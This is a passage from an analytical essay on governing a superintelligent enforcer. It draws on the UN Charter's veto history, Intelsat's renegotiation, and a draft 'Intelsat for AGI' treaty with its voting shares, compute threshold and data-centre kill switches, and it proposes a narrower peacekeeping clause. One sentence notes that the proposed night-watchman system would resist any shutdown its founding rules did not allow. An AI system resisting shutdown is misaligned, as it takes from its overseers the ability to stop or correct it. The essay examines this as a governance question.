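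The reader's most awkward question was why governments would need a superintelligence to make these commitments. They could already agree to retaliate together against whoever broke a rule, and the reader suspected that they don't because they haven't worked out what they want to commit to. If so, a more reliable enforcer wouldn't help them work that out.

### Intelsat and the UN Charter

The night-watchman proposal cites the American Constitution as a reason for optimism about reaching agreement, since the states compromised, even on the slave trade, when a union was strongly in their common interest. The Constitution's later history is less reassuring. It gave Congress a list of powers, including one over trade between the states, and by 1942 the Supreme Court was letting Congress use that power to limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals.

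Forethought's research on an international AGI project looks at Intelsat, whose founders got a quick deal by favouring the United States and promising to renegotiate. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. Forethought borrows this approach for an "Intelsat for AGI", a project led by the United States and eight allies. Its draft treaty is explicitly interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever comes first.

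The UN's founders also expected a review, but it never happened. According to the Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion*, many of them, including Australia, Poland and most Latin American countries, saw the veto as a ten-year trial and expected a conference in 1955 to abandon it. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, count only five amendments since 1945, all made between 1965 and 1973 to accommodate a larger membership. Other changes bypassed the amendment procedure. In 1971 the People's Republic of China took over China's seat after a General Assembly resolution, and Russia later inherited the Soviet Union's. In June 2026, Bellion-Jourdan, in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, was still discussing how to negotiate a review.

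Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was almost inevitable, because both Stalin and the US Congress insisted on one. France's veto was much less certain. Churchill wanted another European power to balance the United States, and France had to be persuaded to take the seat. Their note is based on 20 hours of work, and no expert has reviewed it. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) takes a different view of the veto itself, emphasizing that delegates argued at length over whether to have one, what it should cover and who should get it. If the veto was avoidable, the founders of an AI enforcer have more reason to fight over voting rules at the start, because a rule that one government accepts casually may last eighty years.

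Intelsat's promise of a review probably worked better partly because its members could launch their own satellites, and from the 1970s some did. Members of Intelsat for AGI would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would remove the pressure that comes from members having an alternative. In this respect the project would be more like the UN than Intelsat.

The draft treaty also sets a precise limit that is easy to move. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the project could change this number as AI improved. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for a list of major decisions, which includes amending the treaty but not changing the threshold. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could apparently lower the threshold on its own and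 bring many more companies under the project's control. It could also block any treaty amendment proposed in response.

Forethought's best protection against blocked reversal is to give leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. Decrypting the AI models would also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The night watchman, by contrast, would resist any shutdown that its founding rules didn't allow. A kill switch is crude, and a government could threaten to use it to get its way on something else, but it would let the founders stop the project without a consensus.

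### A narrower clause

To see what a tighter mandate would cost, suppose the founders replaced "keep the peace" with this:

> The system shall stop any state's armed forces from entering, in groups of more than 500 people, territory that Annex A assigns to another state, unless that other state's government has consented in writing. It may disable those forces' weapons and vehicles and may take no other action under this clause. It may track military forces for this purpose but may not give the resulting information to any government. If a party objects to a new reading of this clause, that reading lapses after one year unless every party confirms it.

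The clause names forbidden acts, copying the best feature of Germany's toll law. Its last sentence addresses the problem of blocked reversal. In the voting example, state C could no longer protect a wider reading on its own, because either A or B could let it lapse.

The system would have acted when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It would not have responded to Rhodesia's white-minority government, the Somali famine, the coup in Haiti or the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, where most of the killers were Rwandans in their own country. As written, it also wouldn't stop a missile attack or a naval blockade, and some government would soon send 499 soldiers across a border to stay below its troop threshold.

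New technology would open other gaps. An army of drones has no people in it, so the system would need a new reading of "groups of more than 500 people" to stop one. Any party, including the country that owned the drones, could object to that reading and let it lapse. The drafters at San Francisco refused to define aggression because they feared this sort of problem.

The clause would also be harder to get signed. The United States and China could both agree to "keep the peace" while disagreeing about Taiwan. But Annex A would have to either assign Taiwan to somebody or leave it out, and the two countries would have to agree on which before the system existed.
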